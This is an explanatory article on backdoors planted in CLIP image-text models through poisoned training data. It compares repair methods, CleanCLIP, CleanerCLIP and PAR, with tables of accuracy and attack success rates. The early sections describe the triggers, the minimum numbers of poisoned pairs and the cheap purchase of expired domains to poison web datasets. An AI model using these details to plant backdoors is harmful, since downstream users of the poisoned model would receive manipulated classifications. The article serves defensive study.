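# Removing backdoors from CLIP models by fine-tuning on a small trusted dataset

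## Backdoored CLIP models and the case for repairing them

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that map images and text into a shared space, where a photograph and a sentence describing it lie close together. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021. People use them to classify images and search image collections with text queries, and developers build the image encoder into larger systems that answer questions about pictures.

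A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a CLIP model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It then matches that image to a target label that the attacker chose in advance, whatever the image shows. Someone who cannot retrain a backdoored model from scratch can still try to repair it by fine-tuning it on trusted data. This means briefly continuing its training on a small set of image-caption pairs that they believe nobody has tampered with.

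### How CLIP matches images to captions

A CLIP model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers scaled to length one. Because embeddings have unit length, the inner product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

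Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, computes the cosine between every image and every caption in the batch, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false pairings score lower. The quantity that training minimises is the contrastive loss. Writing $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption, it is

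$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_i\cdot v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_k\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand logarithm compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch, and the right-hand one compares caption $i$ with every image. The temperature τ is a single number that training adjusts along with the encoders. Dividing by a small τ magnifies the differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable.

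In a batch of two, an image might have a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the true caption gets 20.1/22.8, or 88%, of the total, and the loss for this image is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. At a temperature of 1, the true caption would get only 55%, and the loss would be 0.60. At a low temperature, a gap of 0.2 is therefore enough to strongly favor the true caption, even when both cosines are modest.

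The same comparison lets the model classify images. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", embeds the captions, and assigns each image to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is not trained specifically to recognize those classes. It is usually tested on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

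### How poisoned pairs create a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to plant backdoors in models like CLIP. The attacker adds the same trigger to some ordinary images and replaces their captions with ones that name the target label.

Suppose the image in the worked example shows a dog with a trigger in the corner, and the attacker has swapped its caption for one about a banana. The image's cosine similarity with its assigned caption is now 0.1, while a caption about a dog elsewhere in the batch scores 0.3. The loss for this image jumps from 0.13 to 2.13, and training makes large updates to reduce it. The poisoned images share only the trigger, so the way to lower the loss on all of them at once is to make the image encoder map any image with the trigger closer to the banana captions. In principle, training could move the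 caption embeddings instead and leave the image encoder alone. Carlini and Terzis guarded against that by using many different captions for the target, since shifting the embedding of one visual pattern is simpler than shifting the embedding of every caption.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger (here, zero-shot on ImageNet-1K unless stated otherwise). Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Evaluators normally leave out images that belong to the target class, though with 1,000 equally common classes this changes the rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A successful attack has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

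An attacker can backdoor a CLIP model by poisoning a tiny fraction of its training data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the now standard fine-tuning procedure of the same name, trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images. The attack success rate was 95% with 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025% of the data), 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. Clean accuracy with 1,500 poisoned pairs was about 19%, which is low but in line with other CLIP models trained on so small a dataset, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

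The 75-pair result is stronger than earlier evidence suggests. On the same dataset, Carlini and Terzis needed 300 poisoned pairs to reach about 50% success, and 75 pairs had almost no effect when they placed the trigger at random in each image, as Bansal and colleagues did. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and Bansal and colleagues for 64. Bansal and colleagues also used captions of the form "a photo of a banana", which are almost identical to the text the classifier later compares images with. Neither team isolated the cause. The exact number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs is therefore uncertain, but both results put it in the tens or hundreds per 3 million.

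An attacker can get those pairs into a web dataset cheaply. Large image-text datasets are usually lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later, after some of the domains have expired. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 spent on expired domains would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million pairs. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, but can pick addresses whose captions already mention bananas and serve triggered pictures there. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote the paper.

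Research on cleaning uses a handful of standard triggers:

- BadNet: a small square of random noise, 16 × 16 pixels in Bansal and colleagues' version, somewhere in the image.
- Blended: faint noise over the whole image, in a mix of 80% image and 20% noise.
- WaNet: a slight warping of the whole image, hard to see, with no added pattern.
- Label-consistent: a BadNet-style patch only on images whose captions already name the target, with the captions unchanged.
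- BadCLIP: a patch that Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, optimised so that triggered images embed close to both the captions and the real images of the target.

With 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M, BadNet, Blended and WaNet all exceeded 99% success in Bansal and colleagues' models, while the label-consistent attack reached 84%. The label-consistent attack is weaker because its patch appears only on images that really show bananas, which the encoder can already match to their captions without using the patch. But it is much harder to spot in the data because every caption is true.

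### What the backdoor looks like in embedding space

For two unit-length vectors the squared distance depends only on the cosine:

$$
\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)
$$

This distance is 0 for identical embeddings, 2 for embeddings at a right angle, and 4 for opposite ones. Bansal and colleagues added the Blended trigger to copies of 500 ImageNet images from different classes and measured the distance between each copy's embedding and the original's. In a model trained on clean data, the mean distance was 0.4 (a cosine of 0.80), so the noise changed the embedding somewhat but left it near the original. In the poisoned model, the mean distance was 1.62 (a cosine of 0.19).

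That is almost no similarity. In Carlini and Terzis's models, two random images without a trigger typically had a cosine of about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a photograph of a dog with the trigger is hardly closer to the same photograph without it than to an unrelated photograph. Triggered images do resemble one another, whatever they show. Carlini and Terzis measured a cosine of 0.78 between pairs of them.

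In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, this cluster was separate from the real banana images, which stayed with the other clean images at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones (a cosine of 0.25). The contrastive loss allows this separation because it ties images to captions and has no term that ties images to each other. Two embeddings that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the banana caption can have a cosine with each other as low as −0.82. Zero-shot classification depends only on how close an image is to the captions, so triggered images can be classified as bananas even when they are far from real banana images. BadCLIP is the exception because its trigger is designed to pull images towards real examples of the target as well.

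Backdoors can also affect classifiers trained on top of a poisoned image encoder. When Bansal and colleagues trained one using only clean labelled images, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Carlini and Terzis found the attack less reliable in this setting. In some of their models, the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but failed in a classifier trained on the embeddings.

### What the defender has to work with

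The typical defender has downloaded a model that someone else trained. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a recent cleaning method, makes the usual assumptions that the defender has the backdoored model and a small clean dataset, but has no access to the poisoned training data, the trigger or the target class. In practice, the defender may not even know that there is a backdoor. A useful method therefore has to work against triggers its designers did not anticipate and do little harm to a model that was never backdoored.

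The trusted dataset is small relative to the pretraining data. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) clean CLIP models with 250,000 image-text pairs, 1/1,600 of the data used to train OpenAI's CLIP models.

Access to the weights is the assumption that fails most often outside research. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes deployments in which CLIP is a frozen component and the defender has no parameters, gradients or clean data. The defender therefore cannot fine-tune the model and can only screen its inputs or outputs. A company that downloaded open weights and chose not to train them further also has a frozen model, but it can still repair that model, unlike a company that calls CLIP through someone else's service.

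### When to repair, retrain or replace

Retraining gives the cleanest result in principle, but retraining a large model takes more compute than most users have. The largest convolutional model of Radford and colleagues took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs, or roughly 256,000 GPU-hours. Singh and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes two to three orders of magnitude less compute than training from scratch. Retraining is more practical for small models. Carlini and Terzis trained a CLIP model on CC3M in about 100 GPU-hours, and many laboratories can repeat a training run of that size.

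Besides being expensive, retraining on the same data plants the same backdoor again, so the poisoned pairs must be removed first, and an incomplete filter is of little use. Bansal and colleagues adapted a detection method from ordinary image classification, flagging pairs whose image and caption matched poorly according to a clean CLIP model. It caught 65% of 1,500 BadNet pairs, 54% of 1,500 Blended pairs and only three of 1,500 label-consistent pairs. That leaves about 530 BadNet pairs and 690 Blended pairs in the data, while 75 BadNet pairs were enough for that attack to reach a 95% success rate.

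Better filters exist now. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in embedding space, and that standard outlier detectors identify them accurately. Their filter processes CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs. Anyone who still has the training data and the compute for another run should probably filter and retrain, but someone who only downloaded the finished model has no data to filter.

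That person might download a different checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) instead. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a clean public model by fine-tuning it and posting the result. If the suspect file is a re-upload of a well-known model and the publisher still offers the original, downloading the original is quicker and safer than any repair. Repair makes more sense when no equivalent exists, for example because the model was trained on specialised images or because the owner has already trained it much further.

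A different checkpoint can also have a backdoor, even if nobody attacked it. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on the unpoisoned CC3M dataset and found an accidental backdoor. A popular public model from OpenCLIP, the open-source reimplementation of CLIP, had learned it.

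## CleanCLIP, the standard fine-tuning procedure, step by step

CleanCLIP continues training a backdoored model on trusted image-caption pairs. The model learns to match images to captions and also to match each image and each caption to an altered copy of itself. Bansal and colleagues published the method at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023. The defender does not need to know the trigger, the target label or the number of poisoned pairs. Later methods have improved on the 2023 results, but researchers still build on CleanCLIP and compare new methods with it.

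### The training objective

The loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$
L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}
$$

Here $L$ is the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining, $L_{\text{SS}}$ is a self-supervised loss, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. A self-supervised loss works within one modality: it compares images only with images and texts only with texts. CleanCLIP's version is the average of an image term and a text term:

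$$
L_{\text{SS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}\right)
$$

$$
L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot \tilde u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_i\cdot \tilde u_k/\tau}}
\qquad
L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot \tilde v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{v_i\cdot \tilde v_k/\tau}}
$$

The embeddings of the altered copies are $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$, and the other symbols mean the same as in the contrastive loss.

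The image term has the same form as one half of the contrastive loss, with altered images in place of captions. It is low when each image is closer to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of the other images in the batch. The text term does the same for captions. Each term depends only on its own encoder and the temperature, so only the contrastive loss connects the two encoders.

### One batch from start to finish

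Each training step begins with 64 image-caption pairs from the trusted data. The training program then makes one altered copy of each image and each caption.

CleanCLIP alters images with AutoAugment, a method introduced in the 2018 paper of the same name. The paper used reinforcement learning to search for combinations of simple image operations that help a network learn. Each combination has two operations, applied in sequence, each with its own probability and strength. The operations include shearing, shifting and rotating the image, inverting its colours, and changing its contrast, brightness or sharpness. A complete policy contains 25 combinations, and the program draws one at random for each image (*Adversarial AutoAugment*, 2019). For example, a photograph of a dog might come out slightly tilted with washed-out colours, with the dog still recognisable.

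For captions, CleanCLIP uses EDA, short for "easy data augmentation". Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, designed it to get more out of small datasets when training text classifiers. It picks one of four operations at random:

- Synonym replacement: swap some words for synonyms.
- Random insertion: add a synonym of one of the words at a random position.
- Random swap: exchange the positions of two words.
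- Random deletion: drop each word with a small probability.

The number of changes grows with sentence length. Wei and Zou found that changing about 10% of the words worked best across their tasks, which is one word in a ten-word caption. In a 2023 talk, Bansal and colleagues gave the example of changing "A dog wearing sunglasses" to "A dog wearing shades".

The image encoder then embeds 128 images and the text encoder embeds 128 captions. From these, the program computes three 64 × 64 tables of cosines: images against captions, images against altered images, and captions against altered captions. The contrastive loss uses the image-caption table twice, by row and by column, so the total loss has four terms, which count equally when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The program adds up the terms, calculates how each weight in the two encoders affects the total, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce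 it.

### The default recipe and its cost

Bansal and colleagues used these settings for their main experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trusted data | 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M (3.3% of the pretraining data) |
| Epochs | 10 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Initial learning rate | 1e-5, rising over 50 warm-up steps, then falling along a cosine curve |
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Loss weights | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 |

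One epoch takes 100,000 / 64, or about 1,560 steps, so the full ten-epoch repair takes about 15,600 steps and processes 1 million pairs. Pretraining the same model took roughly 1.5 million steps and processed 192 million pairs, because it covered 3 million pairs 64 times in batches of 128. The altered copies double the computation per pair during the repair, so the repair uses about 1% as much computation as pretraining. That fraction would be far smaller for a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of pairs instead of the 3 million in CC3M.

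The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is a fiftieth of the pretraining rate. It needs adjusting to the model. When Bansal and colleagues cleaned a backdoored copy of OpenAI's CLIP, they lowered it to 1e-6 and used 250,000 pairs.

### Why the contrastive loss alone leaves the backdoor in place

Continuing ordinary CLIP training on trusted pairs, without the altered copies, barely affects the backdoor because no trusted image contains the trigger. Two models that embed every trusted image and caption identically have the same contrastive loss on the trusted data, even if only one of them embeds triggered images near the banana captions. Minimizing this loss therefore does not directly favor the model without the backdoor.

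Training could still weaken the backdoor as a side effect if it changed the weights enough. But the poisoned model already handles clean images well, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments it had trained for 64 epochs on the dataset that the trusted pairs came from. Its loss on those pairs was presumably low from the start, so the updates would have been small.

Bansal and colleagues tested each part of the objective separately on four attacks, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M. The cells give clean accuracy / attack success rate, in percent:

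| Attack | No fine-tuning | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 / 99.94 | 18.49 / 99.8 | 13.05 / 0.9 | 18.10 / 10.46 |
| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

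After fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone, three of the four backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time. The success rate of the label-consistent attack, the weakest to begin with, fell by about 13 percentage points.

The self-supervised loss alone removed all four backdoors almost completely, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by 30% to 40%. The formula would lead one to expect this drop, because zero-shot classification depends on images lying near the right captions, and without the contrastive loss nothing keeps the two encoders aligned as each changes.

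With both losses, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the poisoned model's. The success rate fell to about 10% for BadNet, Blended and the label-consistent attack, and to 0.1% for WaNet. A rate of 10% is a large improvement, but it means the backdoor still works some of the time. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a model without a backdoor should call an image a banana about 0.1% of the time, so the BadNet trigger still raised the chance roughly a hundredfold. An attacker who can submit several images needs only one to work.

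Small differences between these numbers may not mean much. Bansal and colleagues report 9.8% for the Blended attack here and 7.2% elsewhere in the same paper, apparently for the same configuration. Noise of that size cannot explain the difference between 99% and 10%, but this table is not enough to conclude that Blended is easier to remove than BadNet.

### What happens to the embeddings

The embeddings changed in step with the success rates. Bansal and colleagues repeated their measurement of the squared distance between images and their copies with the Blended trigger, once after contrastive-only fine-tuning and once after CleanCLIP:

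| Model | Mean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then contrastive loss only | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pretrained on clean data | 0.4 | 0.80 |

After contrastive-only fine-tuning, triggered images still formed their own cluster, almost as far from the originals as before fine-tuning. After CleanCLIP, they were close to the originals, though not quite as close as in a model that never had a backdoor.

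CleanCLIP also weakened the attack on classifiers built on top of the image encoder. Replacing the BadNet-poisoned encoder with the cleaned one reduced the attack success rate against such a classifier from 90% to 3.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 40%. The classifier never uses captions, so CleanCLIP must have changed the image encoder itself and not only the embeddings of the banana captions.

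Cleaning reduced the distance between triggered images and real banana images from 1.5 to 0.5, which is hard to interpret. Taken at face value, it means that triggered images of all kinds ended up slightly closer to bananas than to their own originals, which would be strange for a repaired model. The 0.5 may be the distance between the averages of the two groups, which can be small even when individual images are far apart. Bansal and colleagues do not say how they calculated the distance.

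### Why the self-supervised losses work

Bansal and colleagues attribute their result to training each encoder to organise its own modality independently of the other. They argue that this breaks the false connection the backdoor depends on, between a pattern in images and a label in text.

The ablation shows that adding the self-supervised losses removes most of the backdoor, but not that independence is the reason. There is some reason to doubt that explanation, because the self-supervised losses are computed on the same trigger-free data as the contrastive loss and so don't directly penalize the backdoor either. Any effect they have on triggered images must be a side effect of what the model learns from clean ones.

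The image term trains the encoder to give a photograph nearly the same embedding after a rotation or a colour change, which may also make the encoder less sensitive to other superficial changes, including a trigger. The WaNet result fits this idea, because WaNet warps the image, much as some of AutoAugment's operations distort it, and its success rate fell furthest. But one attack is weak evidence, and Bansal and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the geometric operations. If the idea is right, CleanCLIP should do worse against triggers unlike anything in AutoAugment. Later work on structured triggers is relevant to this prediction.

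Another possible explanation is forgetting. CLIP's pretraining never compares images with images, so the self-supervised task is new to the model and probably changes the weights more than the familiar contrastive task does. Large changes can erase old associations indiscriminately. Bansal and colleagues say that when they used the self-supervised loss alone, the model lost the backdoor along with its knowledge of how images and captions fit together. In the full method, the contrastive loss might then rebuild the associations that appear in the trusted data but not the backdoor, which no trusted pair contains.

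The self-supervised losses can weaken a backdoor once the poisoning has stopped, but they offer little protection against learning one. When Bansal and colleagues applied the same two losses during pretraining on poisoned data, three of the four attacks still worked, with success rates of 91% for BadNet, 99% for Blended and 88% for WaNet. Organising each modality independently was not enough because the poisoned pairs were still in the data and reinforced the false connection in every epoch.

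The ablation also switches the image and text terms on and off together, so it doesn't show how much the text term contributes. This became the main criticism.

### The criticism that synonym swaps are too weak

*TA-Cleaner* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, September 2024) argued that CleanCLIP's text term does too little because swapping in a synonym hardly changes a caption's embedding. Their method later became known as CleanerCLIP.

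To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose a batch contains two image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.1. If a caption has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its altered copy and 0.5 with the other caption's copy, its loss is about 0.01. If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with its altered copy and 0.5 with the other image's copy, its loss is about 0.13, more than ten times as much. The model already distinguishes the two captions' copies so well that it can learn almost nothing more from the text term.

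As evidence, Xun and colleagues embedded groups of synonyms and groups of random words with a CLIP model and projected them onto a two-dimensional plot. The synonyms clustered somewhat more tightly, with an estimated density of 0.0476 against 0.0381 for the random words. This is modest support because the gap is about 25%, such projections distort distances, and any useful text encoder should place synonyms near each other. Synonym replacement is also only one of EDA's four operations. However, Wei and Zou designed all four to preserve a sentence's meaning, and when they embedded altered sentences with a trained classifier, the results were close to the embeddings of the originals. EDA therefore seems poorly suited to moving caption embeddings far.

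The criticism matters most for BadCLIP, the attack with the optimised trigger. Xun and colleagues reason that its trigger moves image embeddings towards the embeddings of the target's captions, so it will keep working if cleaning leaves those caption embeddings where they were.

### How CleanerCLIP builds counterfactual captions

CleanerCLIP keeps the whole CleanCLIP objective and adds a loss on deliberately wrong captions. In every epoch, it randomly samples K pairs from the trusted data and generates two short captions for each.

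The positive caption is a shortened version of the original. A parser finds the verbs that link a subject to an object, and the method keeps one of these verbs with its subject and object. It keeps or drops their adjectives at random. For example, "A small dog chases a red ball across the lawn" might become "dog chases red ball". If the original is only a phrase, such as "a picture of an apple", the positive caption is "apple".

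The negative caption is a counterfactual: a description of a slightly different picture. The method takes the positive caption and replaces one kind of word, chosen at random:

- the adjectives, as in "dog chases wooden ball";
- the verb, as in "dog buries red ball";
- the nouns, as in "nurse chases red ladder".

It covers all three word types because the defender does not know whether the attacker's target is an object, a property or an action. The replacements come from the dictionary WordNet and lists of 3,000 words per type that Xun and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. They asked for a mixture of common and rare words so that the negative captions would spread widely through the embedding space.

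The added loss requires each image to lie closer to its own positive caption than to the other captions in the sample. Writing $p_i$ and $n_i$ for the embeddings of the positive and negative captions, its image-to-text half is

$$
-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot p_i/t_p}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_i\cdot p_k/t_p}+\sum_{k} e^{u_i\cdot n_k/t_n}}
$$

The loss has a matching text-to-image half. The temperatures $t_p$ and $t_n$ are both 0.3 by default. To make this loss small, the text encoder has to separate "dog chases red ball" from "dog buries red ball", which differ by only one word. CleanCLIP's text term does not require such fine distinctions, because the captions it compares usually describe completely different images.

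### The six-attack test

Xun and colleagues tested both methods on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model, which is much stronger than the models trained on CC3M. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They also used the 500,000-pair CC3M subset for cleaning.

Two of the six attacks are new here. SIG overlays the image with faint wave-like stripes, and SSBA hides an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The cells again give clean accuracy / attack success rate, in percent:

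| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 59.32 / 91.28 | 52.62 / 1.88 | 52.64 / 0.45 |
| Blended | 59.35 / 68.7 | 52.68 / 13.29 | 52.61 / 12.84 |
| SIG | 59.59 / 80.08 | 52.17 / 10.06 | 52.36 / 1.41 |
| WaNet | 59.53 / 91.83 | 52.74 / 0.53 | 52.61 / 0.15 |
| SSBA | 58.48 / 50.08 | 55.02 / 3.87 | 54.91 / 1.06 |
| BadCLIP | 58.77 / 99.27 | 52.61 / 69.87 | 51.29 / 17.85 |

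The difference is largest for BadCLIP, which had a success rate of 70% with CleanCLIP and 18% with CleanerCLIP. SIG's success rate was also clearly lower with CleanerCLIP. CleanCLIP already kept BadNet, WaNet and SSBA below 4%, which left little room for improvement, and the two methods worked about equally well against Blended.

As a stricter measure of how much of the association remained, Xun and colleagues also counted how often the target label was among the ten classes closest to a triggered image. An arbitrary label out of 1,000 should be in the top ten about 1% of the time. After CleanerCLIP, the target was still there 47% of the time with Blended and 28% with BadCLIP. After CleanCLIP, it was there 48% and 92% of the time. In many cases, cleaning had moved the target out of first place but not out of the top ten.

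Both methods lower accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, much more than in Bansal and colleagues' own test on a backdoored OpenAI model, where CleanCLIP lowered it from 58.4% to 57%. In that test, however, the BadNet success rate only fell from 94.6% to 17%, compared with 1.9% here. The experiments differ in the amount of trusted data (250,000 pairs against 500,000) and in the learning rate, which Xun and colleagues set 4.5 times as high for CleanCLIP. Their more aggressive fine-tuning probably explains both the lower success rate and the larger loss of accuracy. Whatever the explanation, success rates for attacks after CleanCLIP are hard to interpret without the settings used.

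The lost accuracy seems to come mainly from poorer matching between images and captions. Xun and colleagues trained classifiers on the image encoders of the BadNet models. On ImageNet, these classifiers reached 72.4% accuracy before cleaning, 72.5% after CleanCLIP and 72.4% after CleanerCLIP, even though zero-shot accuracy had dropped by almost 7 points. Someone who only needs the image encoder may therefore lose very little accuracy. Results on other datasets were less uniform. On photographs of pet breeds, for example, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.7% with CleanCLIP and 77.2% with CleanerCLIP.

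### How far the comparison supports the criticism

Xun and colleagues used a base learning rate of 4.5e-6 for CleanCLIP and 5e-5 for CleanerCLIP, about eleven times as high. A higher learning rate moves the weights further and can weaken a backdoor by itself, so some of CleanerCLIP's advantage may come from the learning rate rather than the captions. The two methods had similar accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer than the difference in learning rates implies, but running CleanCLIP at the higher rate would have tested this directly. Xun and colleagues also found that the backdoor's success rate fell further as they gave the counterfactual loss more weight, which suggests that the new loss contributes something.

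The sample size depended on the attack. It was 1,000 pairs per epoch for five of the attacks and 3,000 for BadCLIP, because 1,000 was not enough. A real defender does not know which attack to expect and would have to use the larger sample every time. That is practical, since 3,000 pairs are only 0.6% of the 500,000 in each epoch.

Their results are more convincing than their explanation that the method works by moving the target's captions away from the triggered images. Against BadNet, a sample of 50 pairs was enough to reduce the attack's success rate sharply after one round. Fifty random captions will rarely mention any particular target, so the method can hardly have worked by moving that target's captions directly. Perhaps learning to separate near-identical captions rearranges the text encoder more generally, or perhaps the higher learning rate caused much of the reduction.

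CleanerCLIP also needs captions that a parser can analyze. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) lists this dependence and the extra computation as limitations. The computation is probably the smaller problem, because each epoch uses so few captions. Captions of web photographs usually contain objects, properties and actions that the method can replace, but if a model was trained on product codes or lists of tags, the method would have little to replace.

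## How much trusted data is needed and where it can come from

The experiments described so far cleaned models with 100,000 to 500,000 trusted pairs, all from CC3M. The researchers knew which pairs were poisoned because they had poisoned them. A defender has to decide how many pairs to collect, where to get them and how to check them. These choices can conflict, because fine-tuning on data similar to the pretraining set probably reduces a model's accuracy least, but that data is also the most likely to contain the same poison.

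### How many pairs CleanCLIP needs

Bansal and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs on their models with 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M. The cells give clean accuracy / attack success rate, in percent:

| Pairs used | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.7 / 53.0 | 18.0 / 5.9 | 18.2 / 0.16 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 18.5 / 21.7 |
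| 50,000 | 18.4 / 50.3 | 18.3 / 1.7 | 18.8 / 0.02 | 18.8 / 20.3 | 18.6 / 18.1 |
| 100,000 | 18.1 / 10.5 | 18.1 / 7.2 | 18.7 / 0.1 | 19.0 / 11.1 | 18.5 / 7.2 |

(With the paper's other figure for Blended at 100,000 pairs, 9.8%, the last average would be 7.9%.)

With 10,000 trusted pairs, the attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on average, but none of the four was close to that figure. WaNet almost never worked, while BadNet still worked on more than half of all images. Increasing the set to 50,000 pairs lowered the average by 3.6 points and BadNet's success rate by less than 3. The attacker chooses the trigger, so the worst result matters more to a defender than the average, and only the 100,000-pair set kept the worst result reasonably low.

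BadNet and the label-consistent attack both use a small visible patch. Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by patches are harder to remove than those triggered by noise or warping across the whole image, although people spot patches more easily. Accuracy hardly changed with the size of the trusted set, so a defender could not tell from accuracy alone that 10,000 pairs had been too few.

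The difference in results may come from longer training rather than the number of different pairs. At the default ten epochs and a batch size of 64, 10,000 pairs give about 1,560 training steps and 100,000 pairs give about 15,600, so the larger set also meant ten times as many weight updates. Training on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include this run. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving the self-supervised losses more weight when data is scarce. They base this on a test of the Blended attack with the full 100,000 pairs, which is weak evidence about BadNet with 10,000.

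With enough tuning, 100,000 pairs can do better than the table implies. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used that many to clean two BadNet models, one pretrained on CC3M and one on 6 million pairs. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less in both, with no loss of accuracy. However, they tried many learning rates and picked the best result using the attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger. For models whose pretraining had also included self-supervised losses, even 200,000 pairs were not enough.

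### The same question for PAR

Perturb and Recover (PAR) pushes the model's embeddings away from their poisoned positions while the contrastive loss restores accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested it with 50,000 to 250,000 CC3M pairs on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which they had backdoored by fine-tuning. The two triggers were a patch of coloured stripes (BadNet-Stripes) and faint stripes over the whole image (Blended-Stripes).

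| Trusted pairs | BadNet-Stripes | Blended-Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 57.6 / 99.8 | 57.6 / 95.6 |
| 50,000 | 48.4 / 76.8 | 48.4 / 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 48.8 / 56.0 | 48.1 / 0.5 |
| 250,000 | 53.0 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 0.1 |

The patch is again the harder trigger to remove. Singh and colleagues call PAR effective against it with as few as 100,000 pairs, but that description is too favorable when the backdoor still works 56% of the time. Their claim is better supported for retrieval, where the model ranks captions by how well they fit an image. The target appeared among the top five captions for 22% of triggered images after cleaning with 100,000 pairs, and for 21% with 250,000.

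Unlike with CleanCLIP, accuracy also drops by about 5 points with the smaller sets. This may be because PAR first disrupts all of what the model has learned and then has to rebuild it from the trusted data. Here too, a smaller set probably means fewer training steps, so some of the loss may come from stopping too early.

These results also suggest that a percentage of the pretraining data is a poor measure of how much trusted data is needed. The 100,000 pairs used for the CC3M models were 3.3% of their pretraining data, while the 250,000 pairs used for OpenAI's model were about 0.06% and still removed the Blended-Stripes backdoor almost entirely.

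### Labelled images in place of captions

Someone who only wants a classifier needs far less trusted data. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder on ImageNet photographs with class labels and no captions. The attack success rate was 0% for all four triggers with either 5,000 images (five per class) or 10,000. With 50,000 images, the highest rate was 0.17%.

Accuracy rose with more images, from 12.7% with 5,000 (five per class) to 21.9% with 10,000 and 41.0% with 50,000. The poisoned models had a zero-shot accuracy of about 19%, so with 5,000 images the classifier was less accurate than the model it replaced.

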